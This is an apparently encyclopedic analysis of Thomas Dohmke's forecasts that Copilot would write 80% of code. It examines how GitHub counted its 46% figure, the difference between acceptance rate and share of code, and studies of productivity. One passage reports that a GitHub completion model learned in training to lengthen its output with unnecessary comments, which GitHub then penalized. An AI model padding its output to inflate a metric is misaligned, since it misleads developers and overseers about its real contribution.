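# Thomas Dohmke's 2023 prediction that GitHub Copilot would write 80% of code

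## What did Dohmke predict, and by when?

In mid-2023 Thomas Dohmke, then chief executive of GitHub, predicted that the company's AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, would write 80% of code "sooner than later". He said it was already writing 46% of the code in files where developers had switched it on. Dohmke had made a similar forecast in 2022 and made a larger one in 2025. His forecasts varied in whether they referred to Copilot or to AI in general, and in whether they gave a five-year deadline or no date, so whether he was right depends a good deal on which version is judged.

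GitHub runs a website where programmers store code, track changes to it and work on it together. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request so that colleagues can review the changes and merge them into the project. Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018 for $7.5 billion, and by 2023 more than 100 million developers used it. Dohmke, a programmer from East Berlin who had managed the integration of the two companies, became GitHub's chief executive in November 2021, according to Madrona's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Generative AI-powered Developer Experiences*. GitHub's author note to Dohmke's *Web Summit Rio 2023* (2023) lists him as chief executive until 2025.

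### How Copilot worked in 2023

GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 and released it generally in June 2022, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer (2023). In 2023 it was still mainly a code completion tool, which suggested how to continue the code a developer was typing in the editor, the program in which developers write code. Dohmke described how it worked in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, a podcast from about June 2024. Copilot sent the developer's keystrokes and whatever else was open in the editor to a language model made by OpenAI, got predictions back and showed the best one.

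Copilot's suggestion appeared in gray after the cursor, which is why *Copilots Everywhere* (Dohmke and Yan, 2024) calls it "ghost text". It could be the next word, the next line or a whole function. The developer pressed tab to accept it or kept typing to ignore it, and could steer it by first writing a comment in plain English, such as a request for a test of whether a number is prime. GitHub had also begun to add a chat window. But the developer still chose the file, placed the cursor and judged each suggestion. In McKinsey's *Thomas Dohmke on improving engineering experience using generative AI*, Dohmke described this as keeping developers "as the pilot in charge".

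Copilot also sent usage data, or telemetry, back to GitHub. People quote two different percentages from such data. The acceptance rate is the percentage of displayed suggestions that developers accept. The AI share of code is the percentage of new code attributed to an AI tool, which different companies count in characters, lines or commits.

Suppose Copilot shows a developer 100 one-line suggestions. She accepts 30 and types another 35 lines herself. The acceptance rate is 30%, but Copilot wrote 46% of her 65 lines. If she then deletes ten of the accepted lines, the remaining 20 are retained code (accepted AI code still there after editing) and make up 36% of the file.

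### The Freethink interview

The best-known version of the forecast comes from Freethink's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code “sooner than later”*. Dohmke volunteered it when the interviewer asked whether he had any facts or figures on how the wider community of GitHub developers used Copilot and how it affected their productivity. He replied that GitHub tracked how often customers pressed the tab key and how much of their code came from Copilot. That share averaged 46% "in those files where it's enabled", he said, and had risen steadily since launch. He then added, "Sooner than later, 80% of the code is going to be written by Copilot."

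He named no year, and he offered no argument for 80% in particular beyond the steady rise.

Dohmke added that this did not mean replacing the developer, who would have more time for "the 20% that they're writing". He told Freethink that developers spend only two to four hours a day writing code and the rest on meetings, crash reports and other tasks. 80% of that coding time is 20% to 40% of an eight-hour day, before subtracting any time spent checking Copilot's output. Dohmke said that, for the foreseeable future, developers would have to review all of the code for security, compliance and whether it did what they meant. He expected the skill of breaking a large problem into pieces small enough to hand to the AI to grow in value.

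He also said that the balance between code people write and code AI synthesizes would probably shift "over the next decade". That is a longer timetable than "sooner than later" suggests, but he gave no percentage for that shift.

In the 80% sentence, "the code" seems to mean code in files with Copilot switched on. Dohmke had just given a number for those files and said it kept rising before he said where it was heading. On that reading, he predicted that the 46% would become 80%, counted in the same way for the same files. Freethink's headline suggests a broader reading, in which "the code" means all code everywhere.

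Freethink's interview is undated, but it had appeared by July 29, 2023, when Lifeboat Foundation's *GitHub CEO says Copilot will write 80% of code “sooner than later”* (2023) reposted it. Dohmke said Copilot had gone into preview "almost two years ago". GitHub announced the preview in June 2021, so the conversation probably took place in the first half of 2023 or very shortly after.

### The 2022 versions and their deadline

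Dohmke had already given a five-year deadline for the 80% figure. CNBC, the American business news channel, reported it on October 14, 2022, according to the date kept in DP Tribune's *Microsoft's Copilot AI is making rapid progress* (2022). Five years from that report is October 2027. The full article is available as NBC Connecticut's *Microsoft's GitHub Copilot AI Is Making Rapid Progress*.

CNBC's reporter described the 80% prediction in two ways. In the summary at the top, she or he wrote that Copilot could write up to 40% of programmers' code and was heading up to 80% within five years. Further down, the article has Dohmke expecting developers to accept more of Copilot's suggestions, up to 80% of them in the next five years. The share of code Copilot writes can differ widely from the share of its suggestions that developers accept, as the example of the 65 lines shows.

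The confusion between suggestions accepted and code written may have begun with Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft board member, whom CNBC quoted as saying that developers "took 35% of the coding suggestions from Copilot". CNBC then said that Copilot had added another 5%, bringing Hoffman's 35% up to Dohmke's 40%. But in the same article, Dohmke said that about 40% of code "was written by the AI where Copilot was enabled". He had used nearly the same terms that June in Microsoft's *IR Fireside Chat Series* (2022), where he told investors that Copilot wrote up to 35% to 40% of the code in files where it was enabled. His forecast therefore most likely meant that this share would double. Others repeated the confusion. The Decoder's *Github CEO thinks AI will write majority of code*, for example, says that developers accept more and more suggestions, and in the next sentence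 that Copilot writes up to 80 percent of the code.

Dohmke hedged more in 2022 than he did a year later. CNBC reported his 2022 forecast as "up to 80%", which is strictly a ceiling. He called the forecast "not an exact science", though GitHub expected tremendous growth.

Dohmke gave a second dated version from memory on the Sequoia podcast in 2024. He said he had told the audience at his first keynote as chief executive, in June 2022, that Copilot was writing 40% of the code and that in five years it would write 80% "in those files where it's enabled". That puts the deadline at June 2027, four months before the one implied by CNBC's article. The keynote may be Dohmke's *How we will build the software of tomorrow*, an undated conference talk billed with the question "What if AI wrote 80% of your code?", but nothing confirms the match. A recollection two years later is weaker evidence than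 a recording, though the 40% fits what he was telling investors in the month of the keynote. The recollection also shows that in 2024 he still thought of the forecast as covering enabled files and having a five-year limit.

### "With AI" instead of "by Copilot"

At about the time of the Freethink interview, Dohmke made a more careful prediction in *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), a paper he wrote with Marco Iansiti, a professor at Harvard Business School, and Greg Richards, who worked at the consultancy Keystone.AI. They studied telemetry from 934,533 Copilot users and anticipated that "approximately 80% of code will be written with AI" as developers grew fluent in prompting and new models let them give instructions in ordinary language. They gave no date and no calculation for the 80%.

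Their data also show that CNBC's slip substantially changes the size of the predicted increase. Users accepted about 30% of suggestions on average, while Dohmke was quoting a 46% share of code. To reach 80%, the share would have to rise by a factor of about 1.7, and the acceptance rate by about 2.7.

| Version | Which tool | How the code comes about | Which code | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
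| June 2022 keynote, as Dohmke recalled it to Sequoia Capital | Copilot | Copilot writes it | Files where Copilot is enabled | June 2027 |
| October 2022, CNBC's article in NBC Connecticut | Copilot | Copilot writes it, or developers accept it | Code of programmers who use Copilot | October 2027 |
| June 2023, Dohmke and colleagues | Any AI | Written "with" AI | Code in general | None |
| By July 2023, Freethink | Copilot | Written "by" Copilot | "The code", probably in enabled files | "Sooner than later" |

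The choice of tool matters because developers can switch. If most of them moved to a rival's assistant and it wrote 80% of their code, the June 2023 sentence would be right and the Freethink one, read as a claim about all code, would be wrong. Counting only files where Copilot is enabled avoids this problem, because it excludes files written with a competitor's product instead. It also makes the forecast much less impressive. If Copilot were enabled for half of all new code and wrote 80% of that half, it would write 40% of the total.

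"With" is a far weaker word than "by". If a developer accepts a twenty-line function and rewrites twelve of the lines, she wrote all twenty with AI in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but Copilot wrote only eight of the lines that remain. The phrase could even cover a file she typed entirely herself, using the chat window only to find a bug. Dohmke and his co-authors probably did not mean anything so loose, but they did not define the term.

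Only the two 2022 versions set a deadline. The natural reading of the 2023 statements is that they repeat the same forecast without the date, so 2027 is a fair deadline for them too. A stricter reader could object that when Dohmke said "sooner than later", with the figure at 46% and climbing, he promised something quicker than the four years that remained.

### What he forecast afterward

Dohmke has also been credited with a forecast he did not make on the Sequoia podcast. According to the summary on Sequoia Capital's website, he expected agents to be capable of half of all software engineering work by 2025 and 90 percent by 2028. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task and then writes, runs and changes code across many files by itself, so this would be a much bolder claim than the one about completions. In the transcript, during a closing round of one-word answers, a host asked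 him in what year "we" would pass the 50 percent threshold for "SWE-agent", the name of a particular coding agent. He said 2025. For 90 percent he said 2028, then called that answer "too pessimistic" a moment later. The hosts had opened the episode by promising his view of progress on SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI can resolve real issues from open-source projects, so the thresholds were almost certainly scores on that test. Those scores do not measure how much of the world's code AI writes.

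The podcast also bears on the 80% forecast because by then the name Copilot covered more than completions. GitHub was developing Copilot Workspace, in which a developer wrote down an idea and a series of agents turned it into a specification, then a plan, then code changes. Dohmke saw no sharp break between completions and agents. He defined an agent as anything that loops with a model to get a task done, and was willing to count autocompletion as one. By his usage, code from these newer tools would also count as Copilot's, although the 46% he cited in 2023 came from completions that developers accepted with the tab key.

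His next forecast was higher and vaguer. Steve Lohr reported it in the New York Times on February 20, 2025, the date given in MIT's *A.I. Is Prompting an Evolution, Not Extinction, for Coders* (2025). As reprinted in The Star's *Artificial intelligence is prompting an evolution, not extinction, for coders* (2025), Dohmke said that before long AI could write 80% to 90% of the code created by corporate developers. This is Lohr's paraphrase, so "could" may not be Dohmke's word. The new forecast covered any AI and all code by corporate developers, while the earlier one covered only Copilot and the files where it was enabled. The developer would become "the conductor of an AI-empowered orchestra".

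Since leaving GitHub, Dohmke has founded a company called Entire, which he runs, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. He does not seem to have returned to the 80% figure in public, though he may well have done so in a little-noticed talk or interview. His new company suggests that he now expects more of AI than he did in 2023, when he thought developers would have to review all the code it wrote. The headline of Aaron Holmes's *GitHub's Ex-CEO Bets On a Future*, an article in the technology publication The Information, describes him as betting that people will stop looking at code.

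## Where did the 46% figure come from, and did it support 80%?

GitHub published the 46% figure in February 2023, when it released an upgraded version of Copilot. The figure was the average share of code that Copilot wrote, up from 27% eight months earlier. The increase was good reason to expect a further rise, but much weaker support for 80%, because the share had barely moved in the year before. In June 2024, Dohmke put it at only "about half".

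### What GitHub counted

In a notice to early users, GitHub said that Copilot's telemetry recorded, among other events, whether the developer accepted or rejected a suggestion and "whether or how" it persisted in the code afterward. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, by Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub (2022), gave fuller definitions. GitHub logged the number of characters in every accepted completion and checked that code again at intervals of up to ten minutes. A completion counted as mostly unchanged if the developer had altered less than a third of it.

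Mario Rodriguez (2023), then GitHub's vice president of product, said in his conference talk *The AI Evolution* that the 46% figure was "really just tab, tab, and kind of completions". He seems to have meant that it counted code developers accepted with the tab key, but not code they copied from the chat window. The figure is therefore probably the amount of code accepted with tab divided by all the new code in files where Copilot was on.

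GitHub does not appear to have published that calculation. In the February 2023 announcement, GitHub wrote that Copilot was "behind an average of 46%" of developers' code across all languages. It did not say whether it had counted characters or lines, how many developers it had studied, or over what period. The events that Ziegler and colleagues list don't include characters typed by hand, which GitHub would have needed in some form to calculate a share. It is also unclear whether 46% was an average, because in a companion post GitHub wrote "an average of 46%" in the text but "up to 46%" in the description of a chart.

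The figure also depends on what GitHub averaged over. Suppose Copilot writes 8 lines of a 10-line file and 18 lines of a 90-line file. Its average share per file is 50%, but it wrote only 26% of the lines.

Most importantly, GitHub did not disclose whether the 46% took into account changes developers made to code after accepting it. GitHub had data on such changes. Among 2,047 users in early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues found that an average of 76% of accepted completions were still mostly unchanged after ten minutes, and that fewer than half were completely untouched.

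The 46% figure may have included code that developers later deleted or changed. In May 2023, Bjarnason, in *Here's a 'fun' statistic. Microsoft says that among Copilot users*, quoted Microsoft as saying that 40% of checked-in code was "AI-generated and unmodified". GitHub's *Research* (2024), a study of developers at the consultancy Accenture, found that they kept 88% of the characters Copilot generated. If 46% was the share when developers pressed Tab to accept suggestions, and they replaced whatever they deleted with the same amount of their own code, 88% retention would reduce it to about 40%. The match may be a coincidence, since the Microsoft quotation is second-hand and the retention figure comes from one company a year later.

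### The figures from 2021 to 2024

During 2022, Dohmke was telling investors and CNBC that Copilot wrote up to about 40% of code. That figure was for languages in which Copilot did well, so 40% and the later 46% don't necessarily show a slow rise. GitHub (2022) wrote in its June 2022 launch post that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of code "in popular coding languages, like Python". The 35% figure circulating a month earlier was similarly limited, as Microsoft gave it for languages like Java and Python, among developers who regularly used the preview.

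The average was much lower. The FAQ on *Your AI pair programmer*, GitHub's product page for Copilot, gave 27% on average and up to 40% for Python. The surviving copy of the page dates from December 2022, but ITPro's report on the June launch, *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness*, has the same numbers.

An earlier report had also left out the language limit. Axios corrected its October 2021 article, *GitHub sees uptick in coders using AI assistant*, to clarify that Copilot suggested about 30% of new code in some programming languages, not all.

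| Date | Wording | Which code | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2021, as Dohmke recalled it in 2024 | "about 25% of the code" | Files where Copilot was on | Dohmke and Yan |
| October 2021 | "about 30% of newly written code" | Some languages | Axios |
| May 2022 | "about 35% of the code" | Popular languages such as Java and Python | Microsoft |
| June 2022 | "nearly 40% of code" | Popular languages such as Python, in files where Copilot was on | GitHub |
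| June 2022 | "more than 27% of developers' code files" | All languages, on average | GitHub |
| February 2023 | "an average of 46%" | All languages | GitHub |
| February 2023 | "jumps to 61%" | Java | GitHub |
| June 2024 | "about half" | Probably files where Copilot was on | Dohmke and Yan |

The averages rose from about 25% to 27%, then to 46% and about half. The 25% figure comes from Dohmke's memory. He told Yan that he had not believed it when his team brought it to him, and had sent them back to check the telemetry. If he remembered it correctly, the share rose by about two points in Copilot's first year and by 19 in the next eight months, which is hard to reconcile with his remark to Freethink that it had risen steadily since launch.

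For the average developer, Copilot's share started at 27%, not 40%, so Dohmke's 2022 forecast meant it would triple rather than double.

### How 30% of suggestions became 46% of code

In June 2023, Dohmke and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of about 30%. The rate varied little with experience. It was 31.9% among the fifth of developers who had been least active on GitHub before they used Copilot, and 26.2% among the most active fifth. Dohmke repeated the 30% figure in the GitHub blog post *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle*, and a few paragraphs later gave 46% as the share of code.

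Both can be true, as with the 65 lines. A character count also depends on the length of the suggestions. For example, if Copilot shows 100 suggestions and the developer accepts 30, each 60 characters long, Copilot has contributed 1,800 characters. If the developer types another 2,113, the file has 3,913 new characters, and Copilot wrote 46% of them.

Sixty characters is a realistic length, as Ziegler and colleagues found an average of about 53 per accepted completion in early 2022. The 2,113 is simply the number that makes the answer come out at 46%. Had the developer typed 4,200 characters, the same acceptance rate would have produced a share of 30%. In general, if *a* is the acceptance rate, *L* the average length of an accepted suggestion and *H* the number of characters typed by hand for each suggestion shown, then

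Copilot's share = *aL* / (*aL* + *H*).

So the share can rise without any change in the acceptance rate, if suggestions get longer or come more often.

### What caused the jump

GitHub credited the rise to 46% mainly to a new version of Codex, the OpenAI model behind Copilot. It also listed a technique called fill-in-the-middle, with which Copilot began sending the model the code after the cursor as well as the code before it, so that the model could write something to fit the gap. The third change was a small program on the developer's machine that held back suggestions the developer probably didn't want, and cut unwanted ones by 4.5%. Hiding bad suggestions improves the acceptance rate but doesn't by itself add more of Copilot's code to the file.

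GitHub (2023) reported the gains from two improvements in an article on how Copilot reads a developer's code. In controlled comparisons, fill-in-the-middle led developers to accept 10% more completions, and drawing on other files open in the editor added 5%. Together, these relative gains would lift an acceptance rate of 26% to about 30%, matching the rates GitHub reported for 2022 and 2023.

The increase in acceptance rate is far too small to explain the jump from 27% to 46%. At a share of 27%, Copilot writes 0.37 characters for every one the developer types. At 46%, it writes 0.85, or 2.3 times as many. The higher acceptance rate accounts for a factor of about 1.15, which leaves a factor of two unexplained. Longer or more frequent suggestions from the new model could explain the rest, but GitHub published no measurements of either.

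A change in who was using Copilot may also have contributed to the jump. The preview was free, and more than 1.2 million developers tried it. From June 2022 most had to pay $10 a month after a trial, though students and maintainers of popular open-source projects did not. The fee gave developers who got little out of Copilot a reason to leave, and their departure would have raised the average share of code it wrote even if the tool had not improved. GitHub did not address this possibility. If it explains much of the jump, the jump was a poor guide to future growth, because the effect would not recur once those users had left.

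### Extending the trend to 80%

The share rose 19 points from June 2022 to February 2023, or about 2.4 points a month. At that pace it would have reached 80% around April 2024. Measured from Dohmke's figure of 25% in mid-2021, the rise was slower, at about 1.1 points a month, and the share would have reached 80% in late 2025.

By June 2024, the faster trend would already have passed 80%, and the slower one would have reached about 63%. Dohmke's figure of "about half" is well below both. It is imprecise and could even be the old 46% rounded up. If it means 50%, Copilot's share rose four points in 16 months, and at that rate it would not have reached 80% until about 2034.

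Dohmke's timetable required slower growth than either trend. To get from 46% in February 2023 to 80% by June 2027, the earlier of his two deadlines, the share had to rise by only 0.65 points a month. At that rate it would have reached about 56% in June 2024, so his prediction was somewhat but not hopelessly behind schedule.

The larger problem is that a straight line understates how hard it would be to get from 46% to 80%. At 80%, Copilot writes four characters for every one the developer types, compared with 0.85 at 46%. That ratio would have to grow by a factor of 4.7, about double the factor of 2.3 by which it grew between 27% and 46%. In the example above, even if the developer accepted all 100 suggestions, Copilot's share would be only 74% if she typed as much between suggestions as before.

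The acceptance rate was not heading that way either. Dohmke and colleagues saw "a large runway", because users accepted more suggestions the longer they had the tool, and the effect had not faded after six months. Later evidence has been less encouraging. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding*, which announced a successor to the Codex model, reported a relative gain in acceptance of just 6%. Developers in the Accenture study accepted around 30% of suggestions. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (2025) reported a rate of 33% at the sales-data company, where more than 400 developers took part in the rollout. New users may have held down GitHub's overall average, but rates of about 30% at two companies do not suggest that acceptance was starting to rise to much higher levels.

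Copilot's share could also rise if the suggestions developers accepted were longer. To reach 80% in the example, with 30% acceptance and the same amount of typing, accepted suggestions would have to average about 280 characters instead of 60. But developers seem to reject long suggestions more often than short ones. Developers at Zoominfo accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, which implies that the suggestions they accepted were shorter on average than the ones they rejected.

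In *The road to better completions* (2025), GitHub acknowledged that it had originally tuned Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favor many short, simple suggestions. It had since trained a model that also aimed for code developers would keep, and the number of accepted and retained characters rose by 20%. That is a substantial improvement for a completion tool, but it would raise a 46% share to only about 51% if developers wrote the same amount of code themselves.

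Completions could exceed 46% in some kinds of work. Copilot's share was already 61% in early 2023 for Java, a wordy language with a lot of standard, predictable code. Even if every other language had matched Java, the average would have been 19 points short of 80%.

A completion tool also depends on the developer to keep typing, because typing prompts the next suggestion. Coding agents don't have this limit, but their output is not a continuation of the series that began in 2021. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents often edit files without the developer explicitly accepting each change, so the company counts the lines they add and delete separately from suggestions.

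## What does a percentage of AI-written code measure?

An AI share of code is a fraction:

AI share = new code attributed to AI / all new code.

The numerator and denominator of the percentage both depend on choices about what to count, so two companies can report very different shares for the same work. The percentage alone also doesn't show how much developers' output has increased, since the same share can occur with five times the output or with no increase.

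### How the count changes the answer

Suppose a developer has an AI tool switched on in some files and off in others. In the files where it is on, she accepts 1,000 characters of suggestions and later deletes 200 of them. She also types 600 characters in those files and pastes 600 more from elsewhere in the project. In the files where it is off, she types 1,000 characters.

| What goes into the count | Calculation | AI share |
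| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted code, no pastes, enabled files | 1,000 / 1,600 | 63% |
| Retained code, no pastes, enabled files | 800 / 1,400 | 57% |
| Retained code, with pastes, enabled files | 800 / 2,000 | 40% |
| Retained code, with pastes, all files | 800 / 3,000 | 27% |

If she then saves everything as one commit and labels it AI-assisted, the AI share of her commits is 100%.

The percentage depends heavily on whether pasted text is counted. In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) published Google's formula and reported that AI completed 50% of code characters. The formula divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those and the characters engineers typed, leaving out pasted text. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) added pasted text to the denominator,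 except for whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. For four weeks in March 2025, the AI share was 28.7% with pastes counted this way and 70.6% without them.

Together, the two percentages imply that AI supplied about 29 of every 100 characters counted, while engineers typed 12 and pasted 59. Either percentage is defensible, but each on its own would give a reader a very different idea of how Google's engineers work. GitHub does not seem to have said how it treated pastes in its 46% figure.

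Ordinary autocomplete poses a smaller problem of the same kind. Long before Copilot, code editors could finish the name of a function or variable from a menu, and anyone measuring the AI's share has to decide whether such text counts as the developer's. When an AI tool suggests a name that the old menu would have supplied, the name is counted as AI-written, although the tool has only replaced an earlier form of automation.

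The numerator and denominator may even be measured at different times. Span, which makes software for tracking engineering work, divides the lines developers accept from AI while they work by the lines they finally merge. Span warns customers in *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines* that the result can exceed 100%. A developer who accepts 300 AI lines and merges 200 lines would score 150%.

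To count AI's commits or pull requests, someone has to decide which ones are AI's. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) relied on a label that the company it studied attached to pull requests, but the researchers couldn't observe how the company applied it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI in the pull requests of open-source AI projects and found them in 17% by the end of the study period, which it treats as a minimum.

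The percentage also depends on what counts as code. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, disputed a claim by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI was writing 90% of the code there. Greenblatt thought the share was more like 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% if one included everything at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once and throws away. He based these estimates on public remarks and private conversations, as Anthropic had not published a count.

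### Codeium's two metrics

Codeium, a competitor of Copilot that later became Windsurf, measured its tool's contribution in two ways and showed why a simple calculation can go wrong. Nick, in *The Golden Metrics*, a post on the company's blog, called the first measure characters per opportunity. An opportunity is any editing action, such as typing a character or deleting some code, after which the tool could make a suggestion. The measure is the product of five factors:

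- the fraction of opportunities at which the tool tries to make a suggestion
- the fraction of those attempts that reach the developer's screen
- the acceptance rate
- the average number of tokens in an accepted suggestion (a token is the small chunk of text in which a language model reads and writes)
- the average number of characters in a token.

Codeium's figure was 1.27 AI-written characters per editing action. If each action also added one typed character, AI would supply 1.27 of every 2.27 characters, or 56%. But when Codeium traced the origin of each character in newly committed code, only 44.6% came from its tool.

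Nick attributed the gap to developers editing and deleting suggestions after accepting them, and adding blocks of code by other means, such as ordinary autocomplete. Either alone could explain the gap. The share would fall from 56% to 44.6% if developers deleted 37% of the AI's characters, or if they added about 1.6 characters of other code per action instead of one. Nick didn't say how much each contributed.

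Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* describes how Windsurf calculates the AI-written share of code at each commit. The method counts developers' changes to AI code as their own and ignores large pastes. Until June 2025 it also ignored edits by Windsurf's coding agent. When Windsurf began to include them, the percentages jumped overnight, although nobody had changed how they worked. Most customers had previously seen shares of 30% to 50%, and Cognition now told them to expect at least 85%. Among Windsurf's own staff, the share was 95% in its agentic editor and 41% in plugins without an agent.

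Cognition acknowledged that its count treats documentation as code, gives no credit for deleting old code, and does not track what happens to a line after the commit. It also wrote that AI tends to produce the easy, repetitive parts, which can be ten or a hundred times as long as the core logic. If AI writes 1,000 routine lines and a developer spends the day on 50 difficult ones, the AI share is 95%.

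Cognition argued that a rising share is a fair sign that a customer is getting more from the tool, even if the percentage itself means little. That seems reasonable for one team over a few months, provided the formula doesn't change.

### When the measure becomes a target

Acceptance rate is easier to manipulate than a share of code. Suppose a tool shows a developer 100 suggestions and she accepts 30. If the tool's maker hides the 50 weakest, including five she would have accepted, she accepts 25 of the remaining 50. The rate rises from 30% to 50%, but she gets less help. Nick accused GitHub of something similar, writing that Copilot made fewer suggestions and so achieved a flattering 30%. The post offers no data on Copilot, and Codeium was selling a rival product.

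GitHub's own experience supports the general complaint. Tuning for acceptance had favored short suggestions, but early in training, the model GitHub announced in October 2025 learned to produce longer completions by adding too many comments, the notes in a program that the computer ignores. GitHub had to penalize unnecessary comments. If it had released the model without that change, each comment a developer accepted would have raised Copilot's share of characters without making the program do anything more.

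Developers can distort the numbers too, particularly if their managers are watching. Yonatan Arbel, of the software company JFrog, warned in LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) of a game of compliance: "accept more to show I'm productive". Laura Tacho, chief technology officer of the developer-analytics company DX, strongly advised against using acceptance rate as a key sign of productivity.

Programmers who press tab to accept a suggestion don't always approve of it. In *Reading between the lines* (2024), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues describe programmers who accept a gray suggestion just so the editor will color it, which makes it easier to read. Others accept several lines one at a time before judging them together. Much of the checking and editing then happens after the tool has recorded the suggestion as accepted.

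Some evidence nevertheless favors acceptance rate. Ziegler and colleagues asked the 2,047 users in their study how far they agreed with 12 statements about their work, such as "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot", and compared the answers with telemetry. Acceptance rate tracked the average answer better than the amount of code accepted per hour did, and better than every measure of how much accepted code survived. The second result is surprising, since retained code seems more meaningful to count. Perhaps a suggestion helps a developer even if she later rewrites it.

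But the correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation in the answers. Ziegler and colleagues recommended using acceptance rate only for coarse monitoring. The answers also reflected how productive people felt, which can differ from how productive they were. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher there.

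### From share to savings

A developer who wrote 1,000 lines a week before she had AI could reach an 80% AI share in different ways. She might now write 200 lines by hand and get 800 from AI, producing as much as before with some time to spare. Or she might keep writing 1,000 by hand and get another 4,000 from AI, producing five times as much code.

The percentage of Copilot's suggestions that a developer accepts doesn't show how much their productivity has increased. If the tool shows very few suggestions, a developer could accept 35% of them and hardly notice the difference. Two of Copilot's promoters overlooked this in 2022, in the CNBC article carried by NBC Connecticut. One of them, Reid Hoffman, called his 35% acceptance rate "a 35% increase in productivity".

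Dohmke estimated Copilot's savings from its share of code, suggesting that executives compare 40% of what they spend on developers with the subscription price of $10 a month. But even if the AI's code took no time to check, Copilot would save only 40% of the two to four hours a day that developers spend writing code, or 10% to 20% of their working day. Copilot would still easily be worth buying. If a developer costs $10,000 a month, the subscription pays for itself once it saves 0.1% of her time. But a company that budgeted for savings of 40% would have fallen far short of that figure.

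The share can also understate how much AI helps developers. Google reported in 2022, in *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, that AI added 2.6% of code, while the time its developers took for each coding iteration fell by 6%.

More code may not mean more useful code either. In METR's trial, according to Kwa, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa used this to examine Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a fraction *β* of their time coding, code output has grown by a factor *M*, and AI speeds up nothing else, then a standard economic model puts the growth in their total output at

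*U* = *M*^*β*.

With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the result is about 2.8. Kwa settled on a central estimate of 2.5 after considering that AI code may be wordier and that people now produce code that was never worth writing by hand. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### Experiments and field studies

GitHub's best-known evidence on time saved is an experiment from May and June 2022, described in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023). The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript, gave 45 of them Copilot and paid more for faster work. Thirty-five in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8%, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 21% to 89%. CNBC's statement that Copilot cut "total project time" by up to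 55% probably comes from this result. The experiment covered one small, self-contained task with ready-made tests, which is close to the best case for a completion tool.

The gains were smaller in ordinary jobs. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomized trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Those with access to an AI completion tool finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly be as low as 6% or as high as 46%.

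Neither experiment measured the AI share of code. A study by He and colleagues tracked both share and output at a software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. Over the study period, the AI-labeled share rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3.

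The number of pull requests roughly doubled. If developers had kept up their old work and AI had only added to it, a 90% share would have meant a tenfold increase. Developers instead went from producing about 21 unlabeled pull requests a month to about four, so AI had mostly taken over work they would otherwise have done themselves.

AI accounted for only part of the doubling. He and his colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI with developers whose use had not changed over the same months, and their main estimate of the effect was a factor of 1.46. They found little sign that people were gaming the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of pull requests that the company had to undo did not rise. But each reviewer had twice as many to review, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The company gave its developers unlimited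 use of AI tools, so most other companies should probably expect a smaller effect.

Two larger studies examined whether the extra code led to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times and counted the tasks and projects the firms marked as complete.

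| Study and tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Finished work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demirer and colleagues, completion | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% releases |
| Demirer and colleagues, agents working alongside the developer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% releases |
| Chen and Stratton, assistants | +12%, not significant | +9% | +5%, not significant | No significant rise |
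| Chen and Stratton, agents | +30% | +20% | +23% | No significant rise |

The effects in the 718 firms are much smaller, partly because Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter even if many of its engineers never used the tool. But in both studies, completed work increased much less than code did. Chen and Stratton ruled out an increase of more than 12% in completed work from agents. They traced the shortfall to code review, which took longer and sent more changes back for revision.

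The completion figures from Demirer and colleagues also show that a share of code is a poor guide to output. They come from the second half of 2022, when Copilot's average share was somewhere between 27% and 46%. If developers had typed as much as before and Copilot had added 46% of the total, they would have produced 85% more code. Instead, the number of lines they changed rose by 228%, and the number of releases rose by 10%.

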